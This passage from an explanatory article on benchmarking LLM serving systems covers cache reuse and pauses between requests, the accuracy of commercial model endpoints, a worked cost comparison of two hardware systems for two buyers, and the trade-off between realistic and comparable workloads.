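- how long the pauses between calls are, including time for people to read and think
- how much distinct text the sessions contain, which should be more than the cache can hold
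- how many machines take part and how the system chooses between them
- whether systems may compress saved results, and how the organizers check accuracy if they do
- whether the price and power figures include any extra memory and storage

Pauses between requests are easy to get wrong in a benchmark, because the test runs faster without them. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that sessions in three deployed services spent far more time idle than working, and that the servers kept their contexts during the idle time. In the Chutes trace, 99% of reuse came within 15 minutes of the previous request, so a realistic test needs some pauses of about that length.

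Routing is just as easy to overlook, because a single-machine test can't measure the waste it can cause. Under light load, Chutes sent most of one heavy user's requests to one server. Under heavy load, it spread them over many servers, each of which had to save its own copy of the same context.

The recorded sessions in MLPerf Endpoints and AgentX determine some of these points, including how much text can be reused. Entrants should also publish the cache hit rate and separate counts of cached and new input, so that buyers can judge whether their own service would perform as well.

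### The same model from different providers

Many buyers rent access to a model rather than renting a machine, and the provider may affect how well the model works. In October and early November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested 103 commercial endpoints (providers' online access points) for six models with downloadable weights. It compared each endpoint with a reference copy that it ran itself using the developer's official weights and recommended number format.

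The Endpoint Accuracy Index averages an endpoint's scores on three tests, each expressed as a percentage of the reference's score. The tests consist of 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 difficult science questions and 25 questions about texts of roughly 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis repeated them 3, 10 and 25 times respectively, because the smaller sets give noisier scores. It counted an endpoint as below the reference only if its whole 95% confidence interval was under 100%.

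| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |

Chance can't explain why 24 of the 103 endpoints scored low. If every endpoint had matched its reference, about two or three would have fallen below it by chance. The errors aren't fully independent, since an unusually good reference run would make every endpoint for that model look worse, but the largest gaps are far too big to be explained this way. The intervals averaged about 4.3 points either way, so an endpoint with a real loss of 3% could easily count as in line with the reference.

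Low-precision arithmetic, the usual suspect, was not the main cause. All three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights were in line with the reference. Artificial Analysis instead found four other problems:

- limits on the length of answers, which cut off the model's reasoning
- less reasoning than the reference at the same setting
- errors in tool calls, such as sending a booking number in the wrong format
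- time limits and connections that ended before the model had finished

On one GLM-5.3 endpoint, a limit of 16,384 tokens reduced the science score from 63.6% to 7.6%. Such an endpoint would look fast and cheap in a test that measured only time or cost per request, because it stops early on the hardest questions. A company that needs only short answers might never notice the limit. Buyers should test an endpoint on their own tasks and repeat the test occasionally, because providers can change their software.

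### Two buyers and two systems

Suppose one company processes documents overnight and must generate a billion output tokens within eight hours. Another runs an interactive coding service that must produce 30,000 tokens a second at its busiest and return the first token within two seconds for 95% of requests. Each can rent either of two systems, and electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| | System A | System B |
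|---|---|---|
| Highest throughput, tokens per second | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Time to first token at that load (95% of requests) | 25 s | 12 s |
| Throughput within the two-second limit | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Power at the highest throughput | 12 kW | 15 kW |
| Power at the two-second limit | 10 kW | 14 kW |
| Rent per hour, without electricity | $30 | $45 |

The document company should choose A. One machine finishes in just under seven hours and costs about $217, including electricity. B would need 9.3 machine-hours, so the company would have to rent two machines to finish by morning, at a cost of about $431. Nobody is waiting for the first token, so A's delay of 25 seconds doesn't matter.

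The coding service should choose B. It would need five A machines, at $155 an hour, but only two B machines, at about $93. The service can't use A's higher maximum throughput because it comes with an unacceptable delay.

These calculations assume that the benchmark's traffic matches the buyer's. Suppose the coding service's users pause longer than the benchmark's, so the cache works less well. If that halves the throughput of both systems, the service needs ten A machines, at $310 an hour, or four B machines, at about $186. B is still the right choice, but it costs twice as much as planned. If B alone loses half its throughput, perhaps because it has less memory for saved results, A becomes cheaper.

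An error that affects all systems equally therefore changes how many machines are needed but not which system to choose. In this example, B's throughput could fall 44% below its benchmark result before A became cheaper. A difference that large is possible, since the simple traffic in Xiang and colleagues' experiment led to an estimate of half as many servers as were needed.

### Realism against comparability

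The most realistic test of a server would let real agents use it, but then no two systems would get the same work. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to a coding agent twice, with the same random seed. The number of model calls per request differed between the runs by 12.9 on average, or 76% of the usual number. Average latency was 25% lower in the second run although the server had not changed, so the difference could be mistaken for an improvement in the server.

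Replaying a recorded session removes most of this variation. Pan and colleagues ran one software task 50 times and found that total time varied by 26% when the agent ran freely and by 0.7% in replay, partly because they also fixed the duration of every tool call. But a replay can't show whether a faster setup makes the agent worse at its job.

Realistic benchmarks also go out of date. A test that copied Chutes' traffic in April 2025 would have had outputs several times too long to match its traffic a year later. The most realistic data are often private. Microsoft can't release its traces and plans to publish a traffic generator instead, while Alibaba has released statistical descriptions of its clients.

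These problems strengthen the case for a stable, artificial workload, which can measure change correctly even if its absolute figures are wrong. If the workload stays the same for five years, any improvement in the results must come from the systems. Regularly updating the benchmark's traffic makes it hard to tell whether the systems improved or the test became easier or harder. A simple workload also takes few resources to run and is easy for outsiders to check.

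An artificial workload tracks real progress only while its bias stays roughly constant, and engineers can change that bias by tuning for the workload. Quilici and colleagues report that more than 70 improvements to widely used serving software targeted AgentX, and they expect most of the gains to carry over to production. Similar effort spent tuning for random tokens and an empty cache might have helped users much less. Because a popular benchmark influences what engineers work on, there is good reason to make it realistic even if its results become somewhat less comparable.

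A benchmark can include more than one kind of workload. SemiAnalysis kept its fixed-length tests when it added AgentX, so readers can follow the old series while using the new one for decisions about agents. Neither is enough to determine how many machines a particular company needs. A company that already runs a service can record a representative week of its own traffic, including pauses and repeated text, and replay it on each system it is considering.
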